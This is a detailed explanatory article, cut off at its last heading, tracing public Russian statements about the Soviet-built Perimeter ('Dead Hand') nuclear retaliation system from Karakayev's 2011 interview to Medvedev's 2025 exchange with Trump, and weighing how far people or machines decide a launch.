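# Russian statements about the "Dead Hand" nuclear system, from Karakayev in 2011 to Medvedev in 2025

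## What Perimeter does and what was known before 2011

Perimeter is a back-up communications system for delivering a nuclear launch order when the normal channels have failed. The Soviet Union built it, and Russia still operates it. In the West it is usually called the "Dead Hand". In December 2011 Sergei Karakayev, commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles, said in a newspaper interview that Perimeter existed and was on combat duty, a Russian military term for being in service and ready for use. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president of Russia, alluded to the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Both remarks drew wide attention, and retellings of them tend to revive an older belief that Perimeter is a machine, perhaps now an artificial intelligence, that can fire Russia's missiles without anyone's consent.

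Officers, engineers and journalists had been describing Perimeter in public since 1993, and had always disagreed about whether a person makes the final decision.

### Getting an order out after the leaders are gone

The Soviet Union let only its top leaders decide to use nuclear weapons. That made it hard for a rogue officer to start a war, but it also left the country vulnerable to what strategists call a decapitation strike. An enemy who killed a few people in Moscow and wrecked a few command posts might leave thousands of missiles in their silos with no one authorised to fire them. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 reference book edited by the nuclear weapons researcher Pavel Podvig, gives this centralisation as one reason retaliation might never happen.

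The Soviet Union would also have had very little time to respond to an attack. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes interviews with retired Soviet officials. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, said that satellites could detect an attack about 30 minutes before impact, but that the Soviets did not count it as confirmed until radar had plotted the trajectory, some 14 minutes before the first explosion. Vitalii Katayev, a Communist Party defence official who sat in on the conversation, added that the American Pershing II missiles in Europe could not reach most Soviet missiles, and that he could see no target for them except the leadership in Moscow.

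Perimeter's sequence starts when the supreme commander (today the president) issues a preliminary command, which he can do when the early-warning system reports an attack, or sooner if a crisis looks bad enough. The command connects the parts of the command system so that a launch order, with the codes that unlock the weapons, can pass through them later, but it does not launch anything itself. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, retells an episode from a book by Valery Yarynich, a former Rocket Forces colonel, in which the Rocket Forces' command centre sent out a preliminary command by mistake. A single missile division raised its readiness, and the others recognised the error. According to the 2001 chapter, retaliation without the leader also requires the supreme commander to have authorised it in advance, probably at the same moment as the preliminary command.

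Sensors detect whether nuclear weapons have exploded on home territory by measuring some combination of ground tremors, light, radiation and air pressure, though accounts differ on which. Other equipment tests the link to the supreme commander and the General Staff, the military's central planning and command body. While that link works, the command centres wait for an order from above. If the link has failed and the sensors have detected nuclear explosions, authority passes to officers in a protected bunker, who can issue the launch order using their own codes.

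Command missiles then send the order to the weapons, because the country's radio masts and cables may no longer work. Each carries a radio transmitter instead of a warhead and flies over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, according to the 2001 chapter, broadcasting the launch order and the codes. Silo missiles that have survived the attack launch when they receive the signal, without any action by their crews. Later versions also reach mobile missile regiments, submarines and bombers.

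If the warning system reports missiles heading for Moscow during a crisis, and warheads explode there 15 minutes later, Perimeter's next step depends on whether its link to the General Staff still works.

| Stage | The link survives | The link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars report missiles (machine); duty officers judge the report (people) | The same |
| Preliminary command | The president issues it (person) | The same |
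| Explosions | Sensors register them (machine) | The same |
| Link | Equipment finds the line working (machine) | Equipment finds the line dead (machine) |
| Decision | The leadership orders a launch or does not, while the bunker waits (people) | Officers in the bunker order the launch (people) |
| Command missiles | They fly only if the leadership's order calls for them (people, then machine) | They take off and broadcast the order (machine) |
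| Silo missiles | They launch only if an order arrives (machine) | Survivors launch without their crews (machine) |

If the warning was false, there would be no explosions to detect, and the officers in the bunker would never gain the authority to act. Part of the system's appeal was that a leader with ten minutes to judge a radar report could issue the preliminary command and wait without losing the chance to retaliate.

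Nearly all the argument about Perimeter concerns one cell of the table, the decision when the link is lost. In automated mode, machines gather and pass on the information and a person makes the final decision, as in the table. In automatic mode, once people have switched the system on, it issues the launch order when set conditions are met, without a further human decision. Writers use the two words loosely. Podvig, for example, calls operation with no further human input "automated mode" in one paragraph and "automatic mode" in the next. The last step, the silo launch, needs no crew in either mode, which is probably part of why people call the whole system "automatic".

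Podvig argues that Perimeter is, strictly, only one of many channels for carrying a launch order to the launchers. "Dead Hand" is a loose name for the whole Soviet and Russian arrangement for retaliating after the leadership is lost, including its preliminary command, its reserve command posts on the ground and in the air, and its rules for when those posts may act alone. Object 1335, the command post inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, is one of several posts in that arrangement. Andrian Danilevich, a Soviet general who served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990, had described much the same layout years before. He listed the places from which a launch command could go out: the General Staff, then the command centres of the Rocket Forces, strategic aviation, the navy and the army, "and finally" the system of automatic missiles. His account is in the National Security Archive's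 *Series of five interviews*, from the same Pentagon study.

Development of Perimeter began in 1974 and flight tests in 1979. The system entered service in January 1985, although *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin 2019) gives 1986, citing the Russian defence ministry's website.

### Blair's disclosure in 1993

Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer then at the Brookings Institution, published the first detailed account in the West in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, a New York Times opinion article of 8 October 1993. Blair (1993) drew on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details.

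In Blair's version, the General Staff sends a "fail deadly" message to a radio bunker about 40 miles south of Moscow. The message contains part of the unlock codes and allows the bunker to act alone. Devices there detect nearby nuclear explosions and a break in communications with the General Staff. The apparatus then forms a launch order and sends it through a buried low-frequency antenna to command missiles as far as 600 miles away, which launch themselves. Blair calls nearly all of this "totally automated", but in the same sentence he says a small team in the bunker carries out "certain mechanical procedures". The article does not make clear whether that team could refuse, so it is uncertain whether Blair was describing automatic or automated operation.

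Blair's best physical evidence was an exercise on 13 November 1984, two months before Perimeter entered service. American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart and saw nothing remarkable in them. According to Blair, the first was a command missile from the Kapustin Yar test site. It relayed a launch order to the second, an SS-18 intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to a target area in Kamchatka. This is good evidence that the relay worked, but it doesn't show what triggered it, since the flights would have looked the same whether a sensor or an officer had done so.

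Newspapers mostly left out the small team. The Roanoke Times (1993), reprinting a New York Times story, said that the system, if it existed, was the first known case of a machine readied "to press the button". It also reported that the Russians called the system the "dead hand", and that some American intelligence officials doubted the whole account because it lacked supporting evidence. Stephen Meyer, an expert on the Russian military at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found it "quite credible". Robert Gates, a former director of the CIA, had an instinct that the Russians would not do such a thing, but would not rule it out. In Britain, The Independent wrote that Boris Yeltsin had inherited a "Doomsday machine".

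### Four witnesses who disagreed

By then John Hines, a former American army officer and the Pentagon study's senior author, had been asking Soviet insiders the same question. On 10 December 1992 Korobushin told him that a system was in place to launch all remaining missiles automatically, even if every leader and command centre were gone. He called it *Mertvaia Ruka*, Russian for Dead Hand. A combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure, he said, would trigger the command missiles without anyone having to push a button. When Hines asked about earthquakes, Korobushin replied that the system was not on and was for use only in a crisis.

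Four days later Danilevich told Hines nearly the opposite. He said the Soviets had built the command missiles and considered making the launch automatic, but rejected the idea because they judged it liable to cause an accidental nuclear war. He also thought automatic launch was no longer needed, because better early warning and missiles ready in seconds left time to gather a whole group of decision-makers.

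Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer whom Hines interviewed on 11 September 1993, said that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said that his institute's director and the party secretary in charge of military industry approved it, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it and it was never built. According to Hines and colleagues' record of Surikov's account, Akhromeyev acted on the advice of Korobushin, who had told Hines that the system existed.

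In his own 1993 interview, Katayev agreed with Korobushin's 1992 account. Rijmenants (2010), a blog that summarises the Katayev interview, describes two ways of launching a command missile. The centre could launch it directly when an attack was on its way and there was no time for normal procedures. Alternatively, the leaders could unblock a mechanism that otherwise prevents firing, after which a flash, a seismic shock, radiation or a change in atmospheric density would trigger the launch.

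All four men described command missiles, and none described a trigger that was live in peacetime. They disagreed about whether the sensor trigger ever entered service. Danilevich seems the best witness. His interview survives as a transcript from tape, while those of Korobushin and Surikov are summaries from notes. Hines (1995), in *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985*, the doctoral thesis that came out of the same research, reports that fellow generals regarded Danilevich as perhaps the most credible authority on the General Staff's strategic thinking. Earlier in the same interview, though, Danilevich had spoken of a missile that went up after seismic signs of a massive hit, without saying who or what launched it. Surikov's account gains some credibility because engineers seldom volunteer that the customer refused their design. Hines placed the refusal after September 1984, when Akhromeyev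 became chief of the General Staff. That would fit a system that entered service a few months later with its command missiles but without the automatic trigger, though this is only an inference from the dates.

The 2001 chapter also describes a plan that was rejected, but a different one. Leaders would have activated Perimeter's command post in advance, and the command missiles would have launched unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. The designers worried that the countdown might be impossible to stop. According to the chapter, all indications are that Perimeter was never deployed in that form and that a human order launches the command missiles. The chapter acknowledges that there was almost no information on Russian command and control, and that it relied chiefly on Blair's later work and on publications by Yarynich from 1994. Most of the literature depends on a handful of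 people, so it is narrower than it looks.

### Both versions in print by 2009

Some writers still described Perimeter as automatic in the 2000s. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites the military historian Steven Zaloga in 2002 and Blair in 2003 for the view that the system went into operation with an automatic trigger. In August 2007, Ron Rosenbaum asked in Slate whether an accidental or terrorist explosion in Russia might set off an "antiquated automated dead-hand system". But in the same article, Blair calls the retaliation "semi-automatic", which leaves a role for the people in the bunker.

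Several accounts appeared within weeks of each other in 2009. On 11 September the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington that collects declassified documents, published the Pentagon interviews, in which the four witnesses disagreed. Ten days later the magazine Wired ran an article by Nicholas Thompson, who had spoken at length with Yarynich, one of the people who helped to build Perimeter. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) summarised Yarynich's account. In it, officials switch the system on in a crisis. The system then monitors seismic, radiation and pressure sensors and, if these indicate an attack, tries to reach the leadership. Retaliation follows only if it cannot reach them. ABC News added that the machine "wasn't totally automatic".

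David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, from the same year, also describes a system with people in charge. In the journalist's account, a leader who cannot tell whether the missiles on the screen are real hands the decision to duty officers in a globe-shaped bunker deep underground. A 2009 blog post on Daily Kos presents the same version as a checklist. The officers may launch if the switch is on, the lines to the commanders are cut, and there is seismic and other evidence of nuclear strikes. In this version, "Dead Hand", which Hoffman used as his title, is properly the name of a fully automatic plan that the Soviets drew up but dropped as too risky, and they built Perimeter instead.

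Readers in the autumn of 2009 could therefore come away thinking that either a computer or a person was at the center of the system. On 22 September, the day after the Wired article, the writer P. D. Smith likened the system to the doomsday machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*. "At its heart was a computer," Smith (2009) wrote in *the dead hand*, one that would watch and wait for an attack like a spider in its web. A week later the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American policy group, published a summary of Thompson's article that centered on a man in a hidden bunker with a launch button.

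## Commanders and state media on Perimeter, 2011 to 2020

Most of the people who had described Perimeter by 2009 were retired or foreign, but Sergei Karakayev was a serving Russian officer. He began serving in the Strategic Rocket Forces in 1983, led a missile division and then a missile army, and had commanded the whole force since June 2010. In December 2011, as a lieutenant general, he gave an interview to Viktor Baranets of *Komsomolskaya Pravda*, a popular Russian daily.

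### The 2011 interview

The paper published the interview on 16 December, and probably arranged it because of the Rocket Forces' holiday on 17 December, which marks their founding in 1959. Their commander also spoke to the press for the holiday in 2013, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. In December 2011, TASS reported, Karakayev also said that his force had more than 350 launch systems and more than half of Russia's strategic nuclear weapons. *Komsomolskaya Pravda* took its headline from a remark in which he agreed with Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, that Russia could destroy the United States in less than half an hour, rather than from what he said about Perimeter.

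Asked about Perimeter, Karakayev said, "The system really exists, it is on alert," according to the translation in *Russian "Perimeter". Dead hand on live button*, an article on the Russian military website Military Review. He added that if Russia had to retaliate and could not get the signal through to some of its launchers, the missiles would receive the command from Perimeter. Ryabikhin retells the same interview with "on combat duty" in place of "on alert".

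Karakayev confirmed that Perimeter existed and was in service, and said its job was to carry a command to launchers that the normal signal had missed. The most natural reading of his example is that someone has already ordered the strike but the order isn't reaching every launcher. His words don't exclude a case in which the leaders are dead, but he didn't describe one. He didn't mention sensors, artificial intelligence or a computer that decides, and he didn't say who may give the order if the General Staff falls silent.

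Podvig had described Perimeter in much the same way in 2006, calling it "just a communication system" in a post quoted in The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026). Anyone who already held that view would have learned little from Karakayev except that a serving commander was willing to state it.

That may be why specialists paid the remark little attention. Podvig's website published 12 posts that month, and none of the titles in its index, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *December 2011* (2011), mentions Perimeter. Two of the posts, both from 16 December, covered other announcements by Karakayev. One reported his plans for missile launches. The other, from Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011), reported that the Rocket Forces would start deploying a "fourth-generation" command and control system in 2012, apparently to replace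 a third generation completed in 2008. This was the ordinary control system, which Perimeter backs up in case it fails, though the announcement is easy to mistake for an upgrade of Perimeter.

In later years, Karakayev spoke again about the ordinary control system. According to TASS (2015), he said in December 2015 that his troops had received new equipment for sending fresh target coordinates to a missile by remote control just before launch. In another December interview, according to TASS's *Russian Strategic Missile Forces fully ready to perform missions*, he said that the control system for troops and weapons "consistently demonstrates its reliability". Neither remark adds to what he said about Perimeter in 2011.

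### Kiselyov on state television

The next prominent reference came from Dmitry Kiselyov, who presented a weekly current affairs programme on the state channel Rossiya and had recently become head of a new Kremlin-backed news agency. On 16 March 2014, in a programme about the American response to Russia's actions in Ukraine, he told viewers that Russia could turn the United States into radioactive ashes. Dolgov (2014) reports in *Russia Could Turn U.S. into 'Radioactive Ashes,' State TV Anchor Says* that the programme showed a simulated Russian nuclear strike and that Kiselyov suggested Putin had intimidated President Barack Obama.

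Kiselyov also mentioned Perimeter, calling it "our system of guaranteed nuclear retaliation". The source for this quotation is the Ukrainian commentator Tymchuk (2014), who repeated it the next day to ridicule it in *On the Subject of TV anchor Kiselyov and Radioactive Dust*. Usenko and Usenko give the same phrase in *Truth and myths about Russian nuclear potential*, but they credit the website that had translated Tymchuk and repeat some of its insults word for word, so they do not independently confirm the quotation.

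Kiselyov's word "guaranteed" was stronger than any Karakayev had used. His phrase means that retaliation is certain, but leaves open whether a person or a machine would order it. It is very weak evidence about the equipment, because Kiselyov was not an officer and had no known part in the system. It is better evidence of how Russian state television wanted its audience to think of Perimeter that week, as a threat aimed at Washington, whereas Karakayev had presented it as a backup line of communication.

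### How the press retold Karakayev

In September 2014 Business Insider ran an article by Jeremy Bender headlined "Russia May Still Have An Automated Nuclear Launch System Aimed Across The Northern Hemisphere". The headline presents the system's existence as uncertain but takes its automation for granted. Nearly three years earlier, Karakayev had said outright that the system existed, without mentioning automation.

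Analysts used similar terms. A paper by RAND, an American research institute, on how Russia and the United States could accidentally start a nuclear war lists a false alarm from "Dead Hand" as one of three ways it could happen. It defines Dead Hand as "an automated system" that permits a launch without oversight or real-time commands from the national leadership. Strictly, that definition also fits a system in which officers in a bunker decide whether to launch, since they are not the national leadership, but a reader who stops at "automated" will probably picture a system in which no person decides.

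The fullest retelling appeared in 2018 in the Daily Star, a British tabloid. Relations between Britain and Russia were very bad after the poisoning in Britain of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter. The Daily Star interviewed Bruce Blair, by then at Princeton University, and cited Karakayev's confirmation. Military Review summarised the story for Russian readers, and most details in its summary match accounts from the early 1990s.

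| Detail in the 2018 story | Karakayev in 2011 | Other origin |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter exists and is in service | Said so | Yarynich in 2009 |
| It can pass on a retaliatory order when normal channels fail | Said so | Blair in 1993 |
| A first strike has killed the leadership | Spoke only of launchers the signal could not reach | Blair in 1993 |
| Sensors recognise nuclear explosions | Not mentioned | Korobushin in 1992, Blair in 1993 |
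| A command missile sends out the signal | Not mentioned | Blair in 1993 |
| The system sits in a bunker south of Moscow | Not mentioned | Blair in 1993 |
| A few people of no great rank can run it | Not mentioned | Blair in 2018; he had mentioned a small team in 1993 |
| Russia is improving it | Not mentioned | Blair in 2018 |
| Hackers might attack it | Not mentioned | Blair in 2018 |

Only the first two details came from Karakayev, the commander of the Rocket Forces. The story mentioned his confirmation alongside all the other details, so a reader could easily assume he had vouched for the sensors too.

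In Military Review's summary, Blair calls Perimeter an "automatic system that only needs a few people to operate". The word "automatic" may not be reliable, because the quotation went from English into Russian and back, and Blair had spoken of "semi-automatic" retaliation in 2007. The same translation describes Russia's submarines and bombers as "non-nuclear forces", which casts further doubt on its accuracy.

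The Russian experts who replied to the Daily Star didn't dispute what it said about the sensors. Alexei Leonkov, editor of the magazine *Arsenal of the Fatherland*, told the newspaper Vzglyad that they would detect a nuclear strike automatically from ground tremors, radiation and other signs. He was wrong to add that a command missile would "strike back at the enemy", since command missiles carry no warheads. He disagreed with Blair only about hackers, insisting that both Perimeter and the launchers were fully protected against them. On the broadcaster RT, Vladimir Anokhin of the Russian Academy of Geopolitical Problems joked that the system was "a hundred years old" and said that the British press had revived it to frighten people.

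Leonkov's agreement with Blair may not be independent confirmation. Ryabikhin, a Russian researcher and former Soviet air force officer, wrote in 2019 that what people know of Perimeter comes from rumours, "mostly reported in Western media". If that's right, Leonkov, a Russian magazine editor, may only be repeating what Western newspapers printed about the sensors in 1993.

Ryabikhin reports Karakayev's confirmation and says the system's characteristics are unknown. He then passes on what he calls "unconfirmed information" that artificial intelligence software runs the central part of the system. Because this claim comes only a few sentences after Karakayev's name, a careless reader might well take it as part of the general's statement.

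### Yesin's warning in 2018

Later in 2018, Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of the Main Staff of the Strategic Rocket Forces, made a statement less comfortable for Russia in an interview with the Russian newspaper Zvezda. Donald Trump had just announced that the United States would leave the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the 1987 agreement that had eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles of short and medium range. The interviewer asked what would happen if such missiles returned to Europe and could hit Russia within two or three minutes, and suggested that all hope would then rest on Perimeter, unless someone had dismantled that too.

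Yesin replied that Perimeter was functioning and "has even been improved". But he added that by the time it was activated, Russia would have little left to launch, only the missiles that had survived the first attack. He also said that if the Americans deployed intermediate-range missiles in Europe, Russia would consider adopting a doctrine of pre-emptive nuclear strike.

His point is sound, because Perimeter does not help missiles survive an attack. If an attack destroyed nine out of ten silos before anyone could react, Perimeter could work perfectly and still launch only the missiles that were left. The Russian site Pravda Report made this point in its headline of 9 November, writing that without the treaty the United States could easily destroy Russia's nuclear weapons.

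In *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon*, an article for the American magazine The National Interest, Peck quotes the same exchange, including the remark about having little left, but introduces it by saying that the system "may be back and deadlier than ever". "Back" is odd, since Karakayev had said in 2011 that Perimeter was in service, and Yesin said only that it was functioning. "Deadlier" presumably rests on "improved", though Peck admits that it isn't clear what Yesin meant by the word. Peck also calls Yesin a commander of the Rocket Forces, a post he had not held.

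Peck's article also contradicts itself on automation. Near the top, it describes a Cold War system that would launch missiles without a human to push the button, but it later quotes David Hoffman's account, in which the duty officers in the bunker decide whether to launch.

Yesin's "improved" is vague, but it has some support. Podvig reports that another retired general, Viktor Khalin, took part in an upgrade of Object 1335 after 2005. That command post is only one part of the wider system, so its upgrade may not be what Yesin meant.

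### How much an official statement is worth

A commander of nuclear forces has a reason to say a retaliation system is ready whether or not it is, because the system deters only an enemy who believes in it. Karakayev would probably have given the same answer in 2011 if half the command missiles had been out of order, so his statement is weak evidence of how well Perimeter works. It is much better evidence that Perimeter exists, mainly because it agrees with the accounts of people who had less to gain from saying so, and with the relay flight that American intelligence tracked in 1984.

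By the same reasoning, one would expect Moscow to have advertised the system from the start. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) takes its title from a line in *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a doomsday machine and not yet told anyone. Peck also remarks that it was odd to hide a deterrent from the country it was supposed to deter. Perimeter may have been partly meant to let Soviet leaders wait out a doubtful warning, which needed no publicity. Habit would explain the secrecy just as well.

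Karakayev's silence about the mechanism isn't evidence for or against automation. If a sensor could trigger the launch, he would want to hide the exact conditions from an enemy who might try to imitate or block them. He would also have reason to keep quiet if the last step depended on an officer in a bunker, since he would hardly want to invite speculation about whether that officer would go through with it. Yesin's remark is more informative than most because he admitted a weakness in the system. But he was warning against American missiles in Europe, and saying that Perimeter could not save Russia helped his case.

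Outsiders can check some of what Karakayev says. The Rocket Forces had planned ten missile launches for 2011 and carried out three, one of them a space launch, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2011). In his report, Karakayev added a launch from December 2010 by counting in "academic years". He then announced 11 launches for 2012. This suggests reading his statements closely and inferring nothing beyond what he said, though none of it amounts to a lie.

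Procurement records give outsiders a partial view of Object 1335, a Perimeter command post inside a mountain. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) draws on more than two million military purchasing documents that the Danish investigative outlet collected from a public database. They include orders for the site between 2018 and 2024, among them more than 600 kilometres of electric cable. According to The Insider, purchases peaked in 2020 and 2021, and the plans mention at least 24 underground chambers. Large-scale work on the command post had therefore already begun when Yesin gave his interview, but all he said publicly about the state of the system was that it had been "improved".

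The term "combat duty" is also vague. According to a 2025 publication by a Colonel Y. Andreyev, cited by The Insider, Object 1335 went on combat duty in 2023 after years of trial operation. Karakayev used the same term for Perimeter in 2011, without saying which bunkers, missiles or sensors he meant.

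## Medvedev's "dead hand" remark and the quarrel with Trump in 2025

Dmitry Medvedev was president of Russia from 2008 to 2012 and, in those years, was the person who would have issued Perimeter's preliminary command. He was in office when Karakayev told *Komsomolskaya Pravda* in December 2011 that the system was on combat duty. In July 2025, Medvedev brought up the system in a social media quarrel with Donald Trump and remarked in passing that it didn't exist.

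By 2025 Medvedev had no authority over nuclear weapons. Since 2020 he has been deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, a "largely advisory" role according to *Dmitry Medvedev* (2025), a profile by the French news agency AFP. A Russian nuclear strike needs the president's authorisation and possibly the defence minister's confirmation, the military analyst Michael Kofman told Coffee or Die Magazine. Medvedev holds neither post. Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, said during the quarrel that he didn't consider Medvedev a decision-maker, though his words would have an effect "in the role of a provocateur". The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported this in *Trump Orders Nuclear Submarines Near Russia After Medvedev's Doomsday Threats*.

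### From an ultimatum to two submarines

On Monday 28 July, Trump told reporters that Vladimir Putin had "about 10 or 12 days" to agree to a ceasefire in Ukraine. He had earlier given Putin until the start of September. Medvedev replied on X that Trump was playing "the ultimatum game", that Russia "isn't Israel or even Iran", and that each new ultimatum was a step towards war between Russia and the United States. *‘A step towards war’* (2025), a recap of the quarrel by Meduza, a Russian news site in exile, gives the full text. Lindsey Graham, a Republican senator and ally of Trump, told the Russians to get to the peace table. Less than an hour later, Medvedev told Graham to work on America first and called him "gramps".

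Trump replied on his network, Truth Social, around midnight in Washington as 31 July began. Most of the post was about India, which he had just promised to penalise for buying Russian energy and weapons. He wrote that India and Russia could "take their dead economies down together", and that someone should tell Medvedev, "the failed former President of Russia", to watch his words because he was "entering very dangerous territory". It was his second rebuke of Medvedev that summer. After the American air strikes on Iran, Medvedev had said that a number of countries were ready to give Iran nuclear warheads, and Trump had accused him of throwing around the "N word", meaning "nuclear". *Medvedev Warns Trump Of Russia’s Doomsday Nukes Amid Escalating War Of Words*, the Indian site StratNews Global's version of a Reuters report, gives this background.

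Medvedev replied several hours later, this time only on Telegram, in a post that ended with a laughing emoji. He wrote that if a few words from a former president could make the president of the United States so nervous, then Russia was doing everything right. As for "dead economies" and "dangerous territory", he added that Trump should recall his favourite films about the walking dead, and how dangerous a "dead hand" can be.

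The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", as a precaution in case Medvedev's "foolish and inflammatory" posts were more than talk. *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (Smith, Volskyi and Lukovenko, 2025) pointed out that he didn't say whether he meant nuclear-powered or nuclear-armed submarines. Trump later told Newsmax that they were moving "closer to Russia", and the US Navy declined to comment. The Moscow stock index fell sharply after the announcement and Brent crude rose above $70 a barrel, according to Meduza's *Trump orders two nuclear submarines to ‘appropriate regions’*.

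The Kremlin played the matter down on Monday 4 August. Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that everyone should be "very, very cautious with nuclear rhetoric" and that American nuclear submarines were always on alert anyway, according to Shelton's *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* (2025). He also said that Russian officials could differ in how they saw the world but that Putin decided foreign policy, as the Ukrainian news site the New Voice of Ukraine (NV) reported in English in *ISW exposes Russia’s calculated use of Medvedev’s nuclear rhetoric* (2025).

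Medvedev had posted nothing on Telegram or his Russian and English X accounts since 31 July, according to *Trump Shocked The Kremlin With His Decision To Send Nuclear Subs* (2025), in which the Belarusian opposition site Charter 97 relayed a Moscow Times report. The political analyst Abbas Galliamov guessed that Medvedev was "in shock". William Alberque, a former head of NATO's arms control centre, interpreted the submarine order as a message to Putin that Medvedev's threats carried less weight than they had under Joe Biden. He expected Putin to deal with the situation eventually.

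If Putin did anything about it, he did not remove Medvedev or stop him from commenting on Trump. Espreso's *Russia's Medvedev fires back after Trump calls him 'stupid'* (2025) reports that on 1 October 2025, after Trump had boasted again about the submarines, Medvedev joked on X about a thriller series called "Nuclear Subs for Posts on X" and hinted that there had never been any submarines to find. A year later he was still deputy chairman and still commenting on Trump, according to Lenta.ru's *Медведев высказался о вреде Зеленского Трампу* (2026).

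### A hand that "doesn't exist in nature"

Medvedev borrowed the word "dead" from Trump and applied it to economies, zombies and the "Dead Hand". The joke works equally well in Russian and English, but translators differed on a few words describing the "Dead Hand".

The version in TASS's *Medvedev reminds Trump about dangers of ‘walking dead’* (2025) seems closest to a literal translation. It refers to a dead hand that "doesn't exist in nature". Latin Times (2025) quotes a stiffer version from the American magazine Time that matches it on this point. The words correspond to a stock Russian idiom, *ne sushchestvuyet v prirode* ("does not exist in nature"), which means that there is no such thing. The translation in *After 'Dead Hand' Threat, Trump Moves Two Nuclear Submarines Near Russia* (2025), from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, keeps the idiom's meaning but omits the word "nature".

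| Outlet | What Trump should remember | The denial |
|---|---|---|
| TASS | "how dangerous a 'dead hand' can be, even one that doesn't exist in nature" | Kept |
| Time, quoted by Latin Times | "how dangerous the non-existent in nature 'Dead Hand' can be" | Kept |
| NDTV | "how dangerous the so-called 'Dead Hand,' which doesn't even exist, could be" | Kept, with "so-called" added |
| Reuters, in StratNews Global | "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be" | Reduced to "fabled" |
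| NV | "how dangerous a dead hand can be" | Left out |

"Fabled" is a clever choice because it can mean that a thing exists only in fables. It can also mean famous, and most readers of a news report about nuclear weapons will probably take it that way. Meduza and AFP used "fabled" too. Meduza and Reuters give the boast about Trump's nervous reaction in identical English, so their shared use of "fabled" doesn't show that two translators chose the word independently.

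NV's omission changes the meaning more, because without the denial and the emoji, which NV also left out, the sentence becomes a plain warning. NV also reported that Medvedev had claimed in the earlier post that Trump was "on the brink of war with Russia", but those words do not appear in the post as NV quotes it.

### Joke, denial or threat

It is certainly a joke. The emoji, the zombie films and the threefold "dead" leave little doubt that Medvedev was enjoying himself.

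The denial is harder to take at face value. Medvedev had been supreme commander for four years and would almost certainly know whether Perimeter existed, and the commander of the Rocket Forces had said publicly during his presidency that it did. Medvedev was much more likely being ironic, naming the weapon and denying it exists while expecting readers not to believe the denial. The denial would be literally true if he meant "Dead Hand" in David Hoffman's sense, as the fully automatic scheme that the Soviets considered and dropped, but a laughing emoji is an unlikely way to make a careful point about terminology.

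"Veiled nuclear threat" is a fair description of the remark's tone, but there is no evidence that Russia was preparing to carry one out. Perimeter can deliver a launch order only after nuclear weapons have exploded on Russian territory and the leadership has stopped answering. The sanctions and tariffs Trump had threatened would not set it off. Read strictly, Medvedev was reminding Trump that killing Russia's leaders would not save the United States from retaliation, which is ordinary deterrence and had been Russian policy for decades. Charter 97 went well beyond his words when it wrote of threats to "engage" the Dead Hand. Still, he was bringing up nuclear war in an argument about trade, three days after telling Trump that ultimatums were steps towards war.

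According to NV, the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group that follows the war in Ukraine, argued on 4 August that Medvedev's outbursts were probably part of a coordinated Kremlin information campaign. It argued that they make Putin look moderate by comparison, and that Putin could easily silence Medvedev but chooses not to. On this view, Peskov's remark about differences among officials was meant to hide the coordination.

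Putin's tolerance of Medvedev's posts shows that he permitted them, but not that he coordinated them. A government might let a former president rant because he is useful, or because stopping him isn't worth the trouble. AFP reports that Medvedev's critics see the posts as an attempt to stay relevant in a crowded elite, which would explain them without coordination. Andriy Yermak, then the Ukrainian president's chief aide, suggested to the New York Post that Medvedev might have been drunk when he made his statements that week. Medvedev's silence after the submarine order doesn't settle the question, since he might have been told to stop or might have taken fright by himself.

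### The remark and the submarine order

NDTV's headline placed the submarine deployment "after" the "Dead Hand" threat, which many readers will have taken to mean "because of" it. Trump's announcement was vaguer, referring to "highly provocative statements" by Medvedev, according to the text in Oelofse's *Ukraine updates* (2025). Smith and colleagues noted that he did not say which ones. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Trump deploys two nuclear submarines as Putin tight-lipped* (2025) tied the order to a different post, the one of 28 July about a "step towards war".

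There is still a decent case that the dead hand remark prompted the order. Trump had already responded to the post of 28 July with words, and he gave the order only after the Telegram post. He told Newsmax that "a threat was made" and added, "When you talk about nuclear, we have to be prepared." Of Medvedev's posts to Trump and Graham that week, only the one on Telegram referred to a nuclear system. But Trump had also been annoyed by the remark on warheads for Iran, and Meduza listed that alongside the dead hand when it explained the order. The Telegram post probably contributed to the order and may have been what finally prompted it, but Trump never said so.

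It is also unclear how much the order changed at sea. The positions of US nuclear-armed submarines are secret, and some are always on patrol, which supports Peskov's remark that they were always on alert. Yuri Fedorov, a military expert quoted by Charter 97, assumed that Trump meant two Ohio-class submarines, each with 24 missiles and eight warheads per missile. Together they would carry 384 warheads, but that figure depends on a guess about which submarines Trump meant.

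### How the press explained the Dead Hand

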